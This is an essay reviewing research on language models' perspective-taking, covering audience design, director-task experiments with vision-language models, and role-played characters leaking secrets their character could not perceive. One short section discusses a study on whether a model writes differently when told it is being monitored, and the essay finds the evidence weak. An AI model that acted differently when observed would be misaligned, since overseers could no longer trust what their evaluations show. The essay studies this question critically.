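Two partners may use the same words because they agreed on them or because both would have chosen them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations with a control that the other studies lacked. They took 45 pairs of GPT-5 models and 42 human pairs who had described abstract figures over many rounds. They then created artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with another pair's round on the same figure at about the same stage.

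Human partners shared more words with each other than with people they had never talked to, and this difference grew over the game. GPT-5 showed no reliable difference. The models' wording overlapped almost completely with their partners' wording, and just as much with that of models they had never talked to. This suggests that they shared wording because they were the same model doing the same task. But when overlap is already close to its maximum, an agreement between particular partners can raise it only slightly, so it would be hard to detect.

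GPT-5's accuracy rose steeply in the study by Jones and colleagues, which suggests that its pairs did learn something from playing. Both results could be true if every pair of copies learns from feedback which descriptions work, and all the pairs arrive at similar ones.

### A model of the listener or a pattern in text

When describing New York and San Francisco, the models may have estimated which names the user would know, or they may have imitated how people usually write for such users. Guidebooks explain more than notes between locals do, and a model could learn that difference without considering what any particular reader knows.

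The shift from names to descriptions fits both explanations. The effect on length was weaker when the user wanted to draw, which seems to support the first explanation because the effect depended on what the user needed. But drawing instructions are probably long and detailed in the training data too. The models also didn't shorten repeated descriptions without explicit instructions, which supports the second explanation, but only for common ground built up during a conversation. A model that uses this history poorly could still make good use of a plain statement about what the listener knows.

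The invented monster names offer a better test. An experimenter could give a model 24 pictures with invented names and tell it which twelve, chosen at random, the listener has learned. No text connects "Grampent" with any kind of person, so if the model uses names only for those twelve, it can't be imitating the way people write for locals or visitors. The experimenter could then introduce a second listener who knows the other twelve. A model might still pass by looking up each name in the list, so passing would show that it uses information about the listener, not that it has theory of mind. A harder version would leave out the list and have the model infer what the listener knows from the names the listener uses.

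In a task with repeated descriptions, the experimenter could wait until the model has begun to say "the dancer" and then replace the listener with someone who has not seen the conversation. A speaker who keeps track of common ground would return to a fuller description, as people did with new partners in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment.

### Adapting to who the listener is

Describing a user as from "an isolated region" also identifies a type of person, and models change their writing for different types of people even when nothing suggests a difference in knowledge. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 for short messages about energy and climate, aimed at men or women in four age groups. Islam compared confident words such as "will" and "must" with hedges such as "might" and "could" in the main set of 1,320 messages. A score of 1 means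 only confident words and −1 means only hedges. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 in messages to men and −0.19 in messages to women, and the other two models also hedged significantly more when writing to women. In a much smaller set of 48 messages, words such as "kind" and "caring" were most common in messages to people over 65.

The prompts gave no information about what men, women or older people knew, so these differences reflect the models' stereotypes and not audience design in the sense used here. A study that counts any change between audiences as adaptation would include them too. Ryskin and colleagues' measure of proper nouns is therefore more informative than their word counts, because an unfamiliar user may not know the names.

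### Adapting to being observed

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, kept the conversation partners the same and changed only the observer described in the prompt. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions divided among five prompts. The variety of the models' vocabulary increased between the first and last rounds by 25% when university researchers were described as monitoring and evaluating the debate, 22% when an automated system was, and 21% when nobody was. The smallest increase, 18%, came when researchers were described as the audience but not as monitoring the debate. Messages in that condition were also about 3% longer than in the others.

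On vocabulary, only the first and last of these conditions differed significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 writes differently when watched than when unwatched, despite the paper's title. It does show that mentioning an audience can change the length of a model's messages, even when the prompt doesn't describe what that audience knows. Experiments that mention a new listener should therefore compare a knowledgeable listener with an ignorant one, not only with no listener.

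### Experts and beginners together

In some recent studies, models wrote separate versions of a text for different audiences. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), models answered scientific questions at levels from college student to senior researcher. On one information-based measure of complexity, only 32% of GPT-5.1's responses changed in the right direction. The share rose to 51% when the levels were more widely spaced, from child to expert. The models distinguished the first two levels better than the later ones, so they seem to recognise a beginner more easily than they tell two kinds of expert apart.

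*Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested whether readers could tell if an explanation of an automated task plan was meant for AI experts, experts in the task's field, or non-experts. In a construction example, participants correctly identified 55% of the explanations for field experts, 44% of those for AI experts and 37% of those for non-experts. Guessing among the three would give 33%, or less if some guesses went to the "unsure" option. Readers might still benefit from an explanation without recognising who it was for, but if explanations for non-experts look like the others, they probably weren't adapted much for them.

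Writing a separate description for each listener is easier than writing one that works for everybody. If Ruth is telling a New Yorker and a tourist about the Citicorp Building at the same time, the tourist won't understand the name alone, and a long description wastes the New Yorker's time. She can say "the Citicorp Building, the one with the slanted roof", which is the form people used for names their partner had not learned. Because this description combines a name with extra words, neither its length nor its share of proper nouns would measure how well it works. The experimenter would need to test both listeners and count how often both understand.

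No published experiment seems to have given a language model this task, but *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) comes close. Three language models wrote requests for human help with a robot's task, and the researchers gave the same requests to experts and novices. In a hardware repair task, they recorded whether each request used the names of parts, visible features such as colour and shape, or both. The models did not know who would read their requests, so the study can't show whether they would adapt to a mixed audience. The same design would test this if the prompt told the model that both an expert and a novice would have to follow its request.

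## Acting on a request from someone who sees less

Sometimes the listener has the privileged information, as with the roll of sticky tape that the speaker couldn't see. To carry out the speaker's request, the listener has to set that information aside. Psychologists study such requests with the director task, and researchers have recently adapted it for vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

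### The small candle

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated a participant and a director on opposite sides of a 16-slot grid. The director, a research assistant whom the participant took for another volunteer, told the participant how to move objects to match a photograph. Some slots had closed backs, so only the participant could see inside them. In one grid the participant saw three candles, the smallest of them in a closed slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two candles he could see.

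On 23% of trials like this one, participants reached for the hidden object. They moved it on 17% of trials and stopped before moving it on the other 6%. When the closed slot held something that didn't fit the request, such as a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. A hidden match also delayed participants' final look at the right object by about 1.4 seconds on average.

In a second experiment, participants put the objects in the closed slots themselves, so they knew what the director couldn't see. They still reached for the hidden object on 20% of trials. Just before a request, they had looked mostly at objects that both people could see. Keysar and colleagues suggest that people sometimes start from their own view because it takes little effort, then use common ground to correct themselves. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes a later study where giving the director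 a false belief about the hidden object didn't reduce errors either. Experiments with scripted requests may overstate how often people make these errors, since Hawkins and colleagues found far fewer when directors chose their own words.

The researchers took care to show participants that the director would not ask for hidden objects. The director's photograph had the same slots blocked, and each participant played the director once in practice. In a later version, described in *Role-Play Experience Facilitates Reading the Mind of Individuals with Different Perception*, the rules stated outright that every instruction concerned an object the director could see. Without such precautions, a participant could reasonably suppose that the director had seen the smallest candle earlier and wanted that one.

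### Models opposite a director

Models had trouble with other people's viewpoints even when nothing was hidden. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) asked listeners to pick out a ball that someone had described from elsewhere in a room. Human pairs succeeded about 88% of the time, while the best model listener identified 69% of the balls that people described.

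Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, gave four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, a grid much like the one with the candles. They told the models that the user stood on the other side, had never seen the grid and did not know where anything was. The models chose the right object 88% of the time when no hidden object competed with it, and 35% of the time when one did. The accuracy of o3, the best of them, fell from 98% to 59%.

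Trouble reading images can't explain all of this. Average accuracy still fell from 95% to 42% in a text version of the grid, which had the word "blocked" in each hidden cell. But these figures count only right answers, so some of the mistakes may have involved other objects.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can work out how a string of characters looks to a monkey with another viewpoint. Across 103 models, 76% of answers gave the string as it looked from the camera. But this task requires the model to rotate an image, while the director task only requires it to know what someone can see.

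### Asking first what the director sees

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler scenes. A director faces the model across a table with three coloured blocks, and a partition hides one of them from the director. If the partition hides the largest block and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the model should move the medium one.

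They tested nine models on twelve scenes, with three separate prompts. When they asked only which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71.3% of the time. When they asked only which block to move, the models were right 12.0% of the time and chose the hidden block 77.8% of the time. The third prompt asked both questions, starting with what the director could see, and correct moves rose to 59.3%. (The gap between 71.3% and 12.0% also happens to be 59.3 points, and the paper reports both figures.)

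The averages don't show how much the models differed. With the request alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. Asking first increased the number of correct scenes from none to twelve for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from none to ten for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.4 still got none right.

Zhang and colleagues checked that the models could see the blocks and understand "largest" by removing the partition or moving the director to the model's side of the table. The seven models they retested chose correctly in at least eleven of twelve scenes. But in both controls, the correct block is also the largest or smallest from the model's own viewpoint. The controls therefore rule out poor vision but don't show why the models chose from their own viewpoint in the original scenes.

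Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from a similar question in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. Each of their 160 scenes had three or four numbered blocks, with the largest behind a partition. The director said "move the largest block", and the model had to say which number it would move. In one version of the prompt, the model first had to list the blocks the director could see, which the researchers call the visibility question. Each model answered each version five times per scene, giving 800 replies per model for each version.

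| Model | Hidden block, without the question | Hidden block, with it | Right block, without the question | Right block, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 36.0% | 7.9% |
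| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 56.0% | 55.8% |

The visibility question made the six GPT models choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they listed exactly the right blocks in roughly 90% or more of their replies. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, usually identified the largest block as hidden from the director and then chose to move it.

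Both studies tested GPT-5.5. When it first answered a question about what the director could see, it chose correctly in ten of twelve scenes (83%) in the first study and in 80% of replies in the second. Without the question, it chose correctly in none of the twelve scenes in the first study and in 93% of replies in the second. Its results therefore differed between the studies mainly when it wasn't asked about the director's view.

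Guo and colleagues say their data don't explain the difference, but they suggest the scenes, the labels on the blocks and the wording as possible causes. Step-by-step reasoning may also matter. Zhang and colleagues ran their main test without it, so the extra question may have given the models their only chance to work out the director's view. The models in the later study could reason before answering, with or without the extra question. Neither study tests this explanation.

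### What the question changes

To test whether any extra question would distract a model, Guo and colleagues replaced the visibility question with "How many blocks are on the table?" In the five GPT models they tested this way, counting the blocks changed how often the models chose the hidden block by at most 5.4 points.

The visibility question might also simply draw attention to the hidden block, in which case it should cause mistakes whatever question follows. To test this, the researchers changed the second question from which block the model will move to which block the director means by "the largest block". In three GPT models that answered every combination, the visibility question raised choices of the hidden block by 49 to 88 points when the models had to say what they would move, but by at most 3.6 points when they had to say what the director meant. Their reports of what the director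 could see were about equally accurate in both cases, so they hadn't lost track of the director's view when asked to move something.

Including the director's view in the prompt is not enough either. Models chose the hidden block far less often when the researchers stated which blocks the director could see than when they asked. The question had a large effect on the same three GPT models even when it came after the request or in an earlier turn.

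Small changes to the request also affected which block the models chose. When asked "Which number does the director want you to move?", GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block 15% of the time, down from 91%. Asking which number was on "the block that you will move" led four of the six GPT models to choose the hidden block more often, by 4 to 31 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the visibility question makes models read the request as being about their own view. They compare this to a survey finding that people asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole may leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take the next question to be about its own. This explanation fits less well with the effect of asking the visibility question after the request,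 though a model reads the whole prompt before it replies and could still contrast the two questions.

The GPT models don't show their reasoning, but Qwen3.8-27B does. It interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view in 39% of its reasoning texts with the visibility question and 12% without it. In one, it wrote that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks".

The question also changed the kind of mistake Qwen made. Without it, Qwen chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of those it wrongly thought the director could see the block. With the question, it chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those it had worked out that the director couldn't see it. So the question made Qwen more accurate about what the director could see, but less likely to use that knowledge when choosing a block. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but here it agrees with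 what the changes in wording suggest.

### Telling the model what the director knows

Guo and colleagues' original prompt explained when the director could see a block, but not whether the director knew about the blocks out of view. They then added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about those blocks, so the director's words refer only to visible ones. With this sentence, fewer than 1% of replies from any model they tested reported visibility correctly but chose the hidden block. Without it, the figure was between 11% and 83% for the six GPT models. With the added sentence, asking the visibility question also made almost no difference to what the models chose.

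However, the models still weren't reliable at the task. The six GPT models chose the right block in 53% to 96% of replies. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it, evidently because they sometimes took "largest" to refer to the number. Muse Glimmer-30B still chose the hidden block 18% of the time, but always after wrongly reporting that the director could see it.

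The second part of the sentence makes the task much easier because it specifies which blocks to choose from. Psychologists use a similar rule as a control. In the version that *Seeing Through Other Eyes* describes, there is no director, and participants ignore anything in a slot with a grey background. Adults make fewer mistakes with such a rule than with a director. A model that succeeds with the full sentence may therefore be following a rule rather than working out what the director could mean.

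It helps to look at the two parts separately, as in another comparison. This table gives the share of replies that paired a correct report with the hidden block.

| Model | Original prompt | Told only what the director's words refer to | Told only what the director doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.5% | 3.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
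| GPT-6 Sol | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is the most informative because a model told only that the director doesn't know about the hidden block must still infer that the director can't be asking for it. Four of the six models almost always did so. This suggests that these four could use the director's perspective, and that the original prompt hadn't made clear to them what the director knew.

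But uncertainty about the director's knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another version, the researchers asked models to list the blocks that the director knew about. GPT-6 Sol usually left out the hidden block, but in 36% of those replies it chose that block anyway. It hardly ever chose the hidden block when the prompt included the fact that the director didn't know about it. GPT-6 Luna also responds to irrelevant text. Adding a sentence that said a computer program had drawn the picture lowered its rate by 13 points, a small change compared with the fall from 73.8% to 6.1%.

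### A failure or an ambiguous request

When a model correctly reports what another person can see but then acts wrongly, researchers often treat this as a failure to use that person's perspective. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or represents the other person's view without connecting that view to its actions. Guo and colleagues add the possibility that the test changed how the model understood the request.

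There is good evidence for a real failure outside the director task. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short stories in which, for example, Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps to a supermarket cashier. GPT-4o was 95.6% accurate at judging whether a character like Mary was aware of the problem, but only 49.5% accurate, about chance, at predicting what she would do, such as pay or report the mould. GPT-5 scored 98.5% and 64.4%. The models answered the two questions separately, so the first can't have interfered with the second. Reminding GPT-4o of its own answer about awareness raised its prediction accuracy to 82.8%. Lupu and colleagues found a similar gap in Decrypto when models had to predict an eavesdropper's guess.

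*EnactToM* (2026) reports a starker contrast for agents that have to coordinate in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, seven leading models averaged 45.0% on questions about what others believed, yet none completed a task reliably over three attempts. These two results use different standards, but the gap is still large when both are measured by average score, with Gemini-Pro getting 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the tasks. However, coordinating also takes planning and other skills, so a failed task doesn't show that the agent ignored what its partner believed.

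In the director task itself, Prunty and colleagues' results are the hardest to attribute to ambiguity, because their models had information showing that the user had never seen the grid and didn't have to report the user's view before choosing. GPT-6 Luna's errors are also hard to attribute to ambiguity. When Guo and colleagues asked it which block the director *wanted* moved, it still chose the hidden one 63% of the time.

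The evidence for ambiguity comes from the other GPT models. Without the visibility question, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies, so they could act on the director's view and normally did. Choosing the hidden block can also be reasonable, because people can ask for things they can't currently see. The prompt told the models that they could see every block, asked what *they* would move, and gave them no way to ask which block the director meant, as a human listener in doubt could.

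Comparing prompts that are identical except for the visibility question can show whether the question caused a particular mistake. If Guo and colleagues had tested GPT-5.6 Terra only with the question, they would have recorded a severe failure to use the director's perspective. Without the question, Terra chose the hidden block less than 4% of the time, so the question caused nearly all of those mistakes in these scenes. GPT-6 Luna chose the hidden block 37% of the time even without the question, so the question can't explain that rate. The same comparison would help in other tests that ask for a report first, perhaps including role-plays where a character repeats something it could not have heard.

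We can't tell from the pairs whether the remaining mistakes come from a failure or from a different reading of the request. Even if the request is ambiguous, the behaviour isn't harmless, because someone who relies on a robot to fetch things will still get the wrong block. A passing question about what that person can see shouldn't change which block the robot brings.

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable GPT model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies with the visibility question, and in no more than 4 of 800 with any other wording it received. The researchers didn't test it without the question, but the question can't have caused many mistakes when the model made so few. Gemini 3.0 Pro had a perfect score in the earlier study, so both sets of requests were clear enough for at least one model to take the director's view almost every time. These models may be better at working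 out what a speaker needs, or they may have recognised a famous psychology experiment and known the expected answer. Guo and colleagues did not give their prompts to people, so it is unclear how often a human listener would choose the hidden block.

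## Playing a character who knows less than the model

In the director task, a model acts on the words of someone who sees less than it does, but in games and simulations it often has to speak as such a person. Suppose a character who knows no Spanish is standing near two mechanics when one tells the other, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. Her companion asks her what the mechanics were talking about. She doesn't know, but the model writing her answer has read and understood the sentence.

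This situation arises because developers usually have the program keep one record of the whole scene, including who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. The program puts this record into a prompt and has a model speak for one character at a time. The prompt therefore contains both the secret and a note that the character missed it.

### The curse of knowledge in people

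People find it hard to set aside what they know when they speak or judge from the viewpoint of someone who knows less. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom tested adults for it in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance, on average, that she would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it had moved.

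The true effect is probably much smaller. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment and estimated an effect less than half as large. In the biggest version, with about 300 people in each group, the group averages were 22% and 17%. They suggest that such a small bias would rarely matter in everyday life.

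Speakers seem more likely to reveal private information when they are trying to keep it secret. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (2006), Lane, Groisman and Ferreira had speakers describe shapes to a partner who couldn't see one of them. If the speaker had to describe a small triangle and the hidden shape was a large one, saying "the small triangle" gave the partner a clue to the hidden shape. Partners earned extra points for guessing it, according to *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2018). Half the time, Lane and colleagues told speakers to conceal the hidden shape, and speakers then referred to it more often than without the instruction.

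Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011), in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, found the same effect with 42 speakers. When the hidden shape differed in size, speakers mentioned size in 36% of their descriptions without the instruction and 52% with it. The researchers' explanation is that people who try not to mention something have to keep checking that they haven't, which keeps it in mind. Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers revealed the most when they were both told to keep quiet and offered money to do so. Damen and colleagues first asked some speakers which shapes their partner could see, much like the visibility question in the director task, and speakers still referred to the hidden shape.

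### Twin scenes

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether language models reveal what their characters couldn't have perceived. Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. The twins are needed because counting how often a character mentions the secret would include guesses. A character could guess, for example, that something is in the church.

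In one pair, a character called Mira is present when Alex speaks, but the prompt marks his words as inaudible to her. In version A, Alex says that the glove is in the church. In version B, he says that the broom is in the stairwell. Mira's companion then asks what she found out about the item and its location. A reply scores 1 if it names the object or place from its own version, and loses 1 if it names the object or place from the other version. Net use is the average of these scores, in percentage points.

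| Mira's replies | Score in version A | Score in version B | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the glove in A and the broom in B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100 |
| Suggests the church in both | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Says in both that she heard nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A guess that ignores the hidden fact is right in one version and wrong in the other, so the two results cancel out. Qwen3.5-9B gave the first kind of reply. In version A, its Mira said "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and in version B she said the same about the broom and the stairwell. When Zhang separately asked the model whether Mira had heard Alex, it correctly answered no.

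A model could also get a net use of zero by never repeating anything. Each scene therefore has a control in which the character can hear or understand the speech, and Zhang records permitted use, which is how often the character then uses what was said. A good model should have high permitted use and a net use near zero.

### Speech the character missed

Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters each. The characters came from a role-playing game. In some scenes, they were present when someone spoke Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which weren't on their list of known languages. In other scenes, the speech was in English, but a flag marked them as unable to hear it.

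Net use was 66.7 points for speech that the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech that it couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 on both. When a reply had to name both the object and the place to count, net use was 47.8 and 54.5 points, respectively. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the right object or place, so the models were getting the information from the speech.

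Characters revealed the most when their companion asked what the others had said, with a net use of 81.7 points for foreign speech. Net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught the words, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. Answering those last two questions didn't require the content of the speech, so the models weren't revealing it just to give the companion an answer.

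When asked outside the role-play, ten of the 11 models correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand the foreign speech. GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood it. In the scenes that models got right, net use was 68.4 points, about the same as overall. Two of the other ten models often misread the flag for unheard speech, which may explain some of their leakage in scenes with unheard speech.

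Sometimes a model contradicted itself within one reply. One character said "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot as well. Qwen3.5-9B's Mira added that Alex hadn't been speaking to her directly, as if being out of earshot only meant that the remark was for someone else.

Most of the models in Zhang's study could answer a question about what a character knew but did not use the answer when they spoke as the character. Older models had trouble with the question itself. In *DIAMONDs* (2025), which tested models on conversations about numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 80.0% of questions about the whole conversation but only 55.1% of those that required it to consider what a particular participant had access to.

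Larger models weren't consistently better. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points for the smallest model to 82.7 for the 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest may have leaked less because it was worse at understanding or using the speech.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

In a second study, Zhang added actions that the character couldn't see and private messages that it couldn't read. The main results come from 96 scenes with invented characters, so the models couldn't draw on anything they had learned about a famous game. The last column shows how much the hidden fact changed where characters looked for the object.

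| What the character missed | What it could still notice | Net use, 11 models | Effect on searches, 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | Nothing | 74.7 | 63.3 |
| Speech in an unknown language | Someone speaking that language | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| Where someone put an object | Someone putting something away | 60.6 | 49.2 |
| A private message | Someone sending a message | 72.0 | 55.5 |

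In the searches, characters chose between two places, A and B. Zhang compared how often they chose A when the hidden fact pointed to A and when it pointed to B. A character that didn't know the fact should choose A equally often in both cases, but the rates differed by 49 to 63 percentage points.

Playing a character who knows less than the model is somewhat harder than keeping a file confidential. An assistant with a confidential file can often use what it knows as long as it doesn't tell the wrong person, but a character who missed a conversation should neither mention what was said nor act on it. For example, a guard in a hide-and-seek game spoils it by walking straight to the right room, even if he says nothing.

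The same four models also kept using the information after four unrelated exchanges, with net use still between 51 and 71 points. For foreign speech, net use rose from 43 to 58 points, so characters became more likely to reveal the content of speech they hadn't understood.

### Proprietary models

Zhang then tested six proprietary models on the main conditions of the first study. The companion always asked what the others had said. This question had made the open-weight models leak most, at 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech.

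Five of the six rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point in every condition, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. All five used the speech in about 99% of replies when their characters could understand it, so they weren't simply refusing to pass things on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much larger open-weight model than the first 11, but it still scored 71.2 for foreign speech and 78.3 for unheard speech.

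Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception among the proprietary models. Its net use was 26.0 points when the prompt listed only the character's languages. Adding an explicit flag that the character didn't understand the speech lowered the open-weight models' average but raised Sonnet's net use to 35.8. Zhang had run the proprietary models at their lowest reasoning settings. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's net use fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, and it still used everything its character was allowed to know.

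Extra reasoning helped the open-weight models less. Turning it on for seven of them barely changed net use for foreign speech. Average net use for unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. In one case its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still gave the location of the wallet. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, predicted what characters would do with 84.1% accuracy, while GPT-4o was near chance. Extra reasoning seems to help only if the model applies what it has worked out about the character.

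### The same boundary in a different format

Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was 51 points in the first study and only 4 in an early set of scenes from the second. The boundary was the same, but the prompts were written differently. To find out which difference mattered, Zhang started with the second study's prompts and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from the first.

| Model | Original prompt | Character description changed | Layout of the scene record changed | Question changed | All four parts changed |
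|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 1 | 61 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 13 |

The fourth part, the general instructions, made little difference to the three open-weight models in the table. All the figures are net use, in points, for unheard speech with a flag saying the character couldn't hear it.

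Changing only the layout of the record took Gemma from never using the speech to using it in most replies. Qwen3.8-27B was hardly affected by the layout and depended instead on the character description. Neither change gave the character a new way to hear what was said. Both results recurred on 96 new scenes, where the same changes raised Gemma from 0 to 96 points and Qwen from 6 to 72.

Testing one change at a time can miss a problem, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither of the two single changes Zhang tried affected the model, but all four together raised its net use to 21.4. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes. This is good evidence that those four models can handle both formats, although Zhang ran each condition only once and used short scenes with a single hidden fact.

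The wording also affects whether models seem more likely to leak speech their character didn't hear or speech it didn't understand. When a flag marked each utterance as unheard or not understood, the open-weight models leaked unheard speech 27.1 points more than speech that wasn't understood. Saying in the narration that the character couldn't hear, instead of using a flag, lowered net use of unheard speech by 25.8 points. Researchers comparing the two kinds of ignorance therefore have to state both in the same way.

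### Speaking as the character or writing the scene

Zhang suspects that models learned from fiction to give characters knowledge they shouldn't have. Novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things their characters fail to notice, so continuing a scene usually means using all the information in the text. If models treat role-play as continuing a scene, they should leak about as much when asked to play a character as when asked to write the character's line as the scene's author.

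As authors, the open-weight models scored nearly the same as in role-play, with 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, about 6 points less. This fits Zhang's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two prompts share the same scene, and a model that just repeats the most relevant fact in its prompt would also get similar scores on both. Examining the models' internal activity might help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang didn't do this.

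In these experiments, warnings generally helped the models or did nothing, whereas they backfired on Lane and colleagues' speakers. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points. In another test, a general instruction to respect the limits of what characters know roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, but left Qwen3.5-9B at about 84 points. The comparison with people is inexact because the models were told what the character knew, while people were told to conceal a particular fact. The closest thing to a backfire was Sonnet's higher score with the more explicit flag, and no other model showed this.

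### Showing the model only what the character perceives

The most reliable remedy was to remove the secret from the model's input. In Zhang's "character view", the program keeps every event that the character can perceive and replaces the others with whatever the character could still notice about them. For example, the model reads that Alex appears to put something away, but not where he hid the glove. Across the 11 open-weight models, this lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero and removed the effect on searches.

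A model can't repeat something it never received, so the more useful result is that the filter removed nothing else. Use of permitted information stayed about the same, and in the four models tested, characters always reported the part of the event they could notice. When the program deleted the whole event, they reported that part only 32% of the time, so a character who should have seen Alex putting something away usually didn't mention it.

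Filtering what each character knows makes more work for the designer. The program needs a correct record of who can see, hear or understand each event, and somebody has to decide what the others would notice. If a door closes halfway through a conversation, a single entry saying that the guard heard the conversation is wrong. Any error in the record becomes an error in what the character knows, and the model cannot detect it. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used a simple version of such a filter in a simulated social world. Strangers saw nothing of each other's profiles, acquaintances saw a few details such as occupation, and friends saw everything except secrets.

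Without such a record, the designer can ask the model to filter what the character knows. Zhang had models first list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This lowered net use by an average of 64.7%, whereas asking GPT models what the director could see often made them choose the wrong block. The list may have worked better because it gave the models something specific to answer from. But six of the 11 models listed speech the character hadn't heard as something the character had heard, in 39% to 93% of cases, and the method fails when the list contains the secret.

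Having the model rewrite the scene from the character's viewpoint caused the opposite problem, because the rewrite often left out things the character was entitled to know. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese. For such speech, the rate at which the model used what the character was allowed to know fell from 86% to zero.

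Filtering a prompt can't remove what a model learned in training, such as how to read. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models played Norwegian fifth-graders taking a reading test. Real pupils got 68.7% of the answers right on average, while the strongest models came close to 98%. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than these models did. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this problem competence leakage and looks for it in conversations between human teachers and simulated young learners.

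### Simulated conversations and simulated societies

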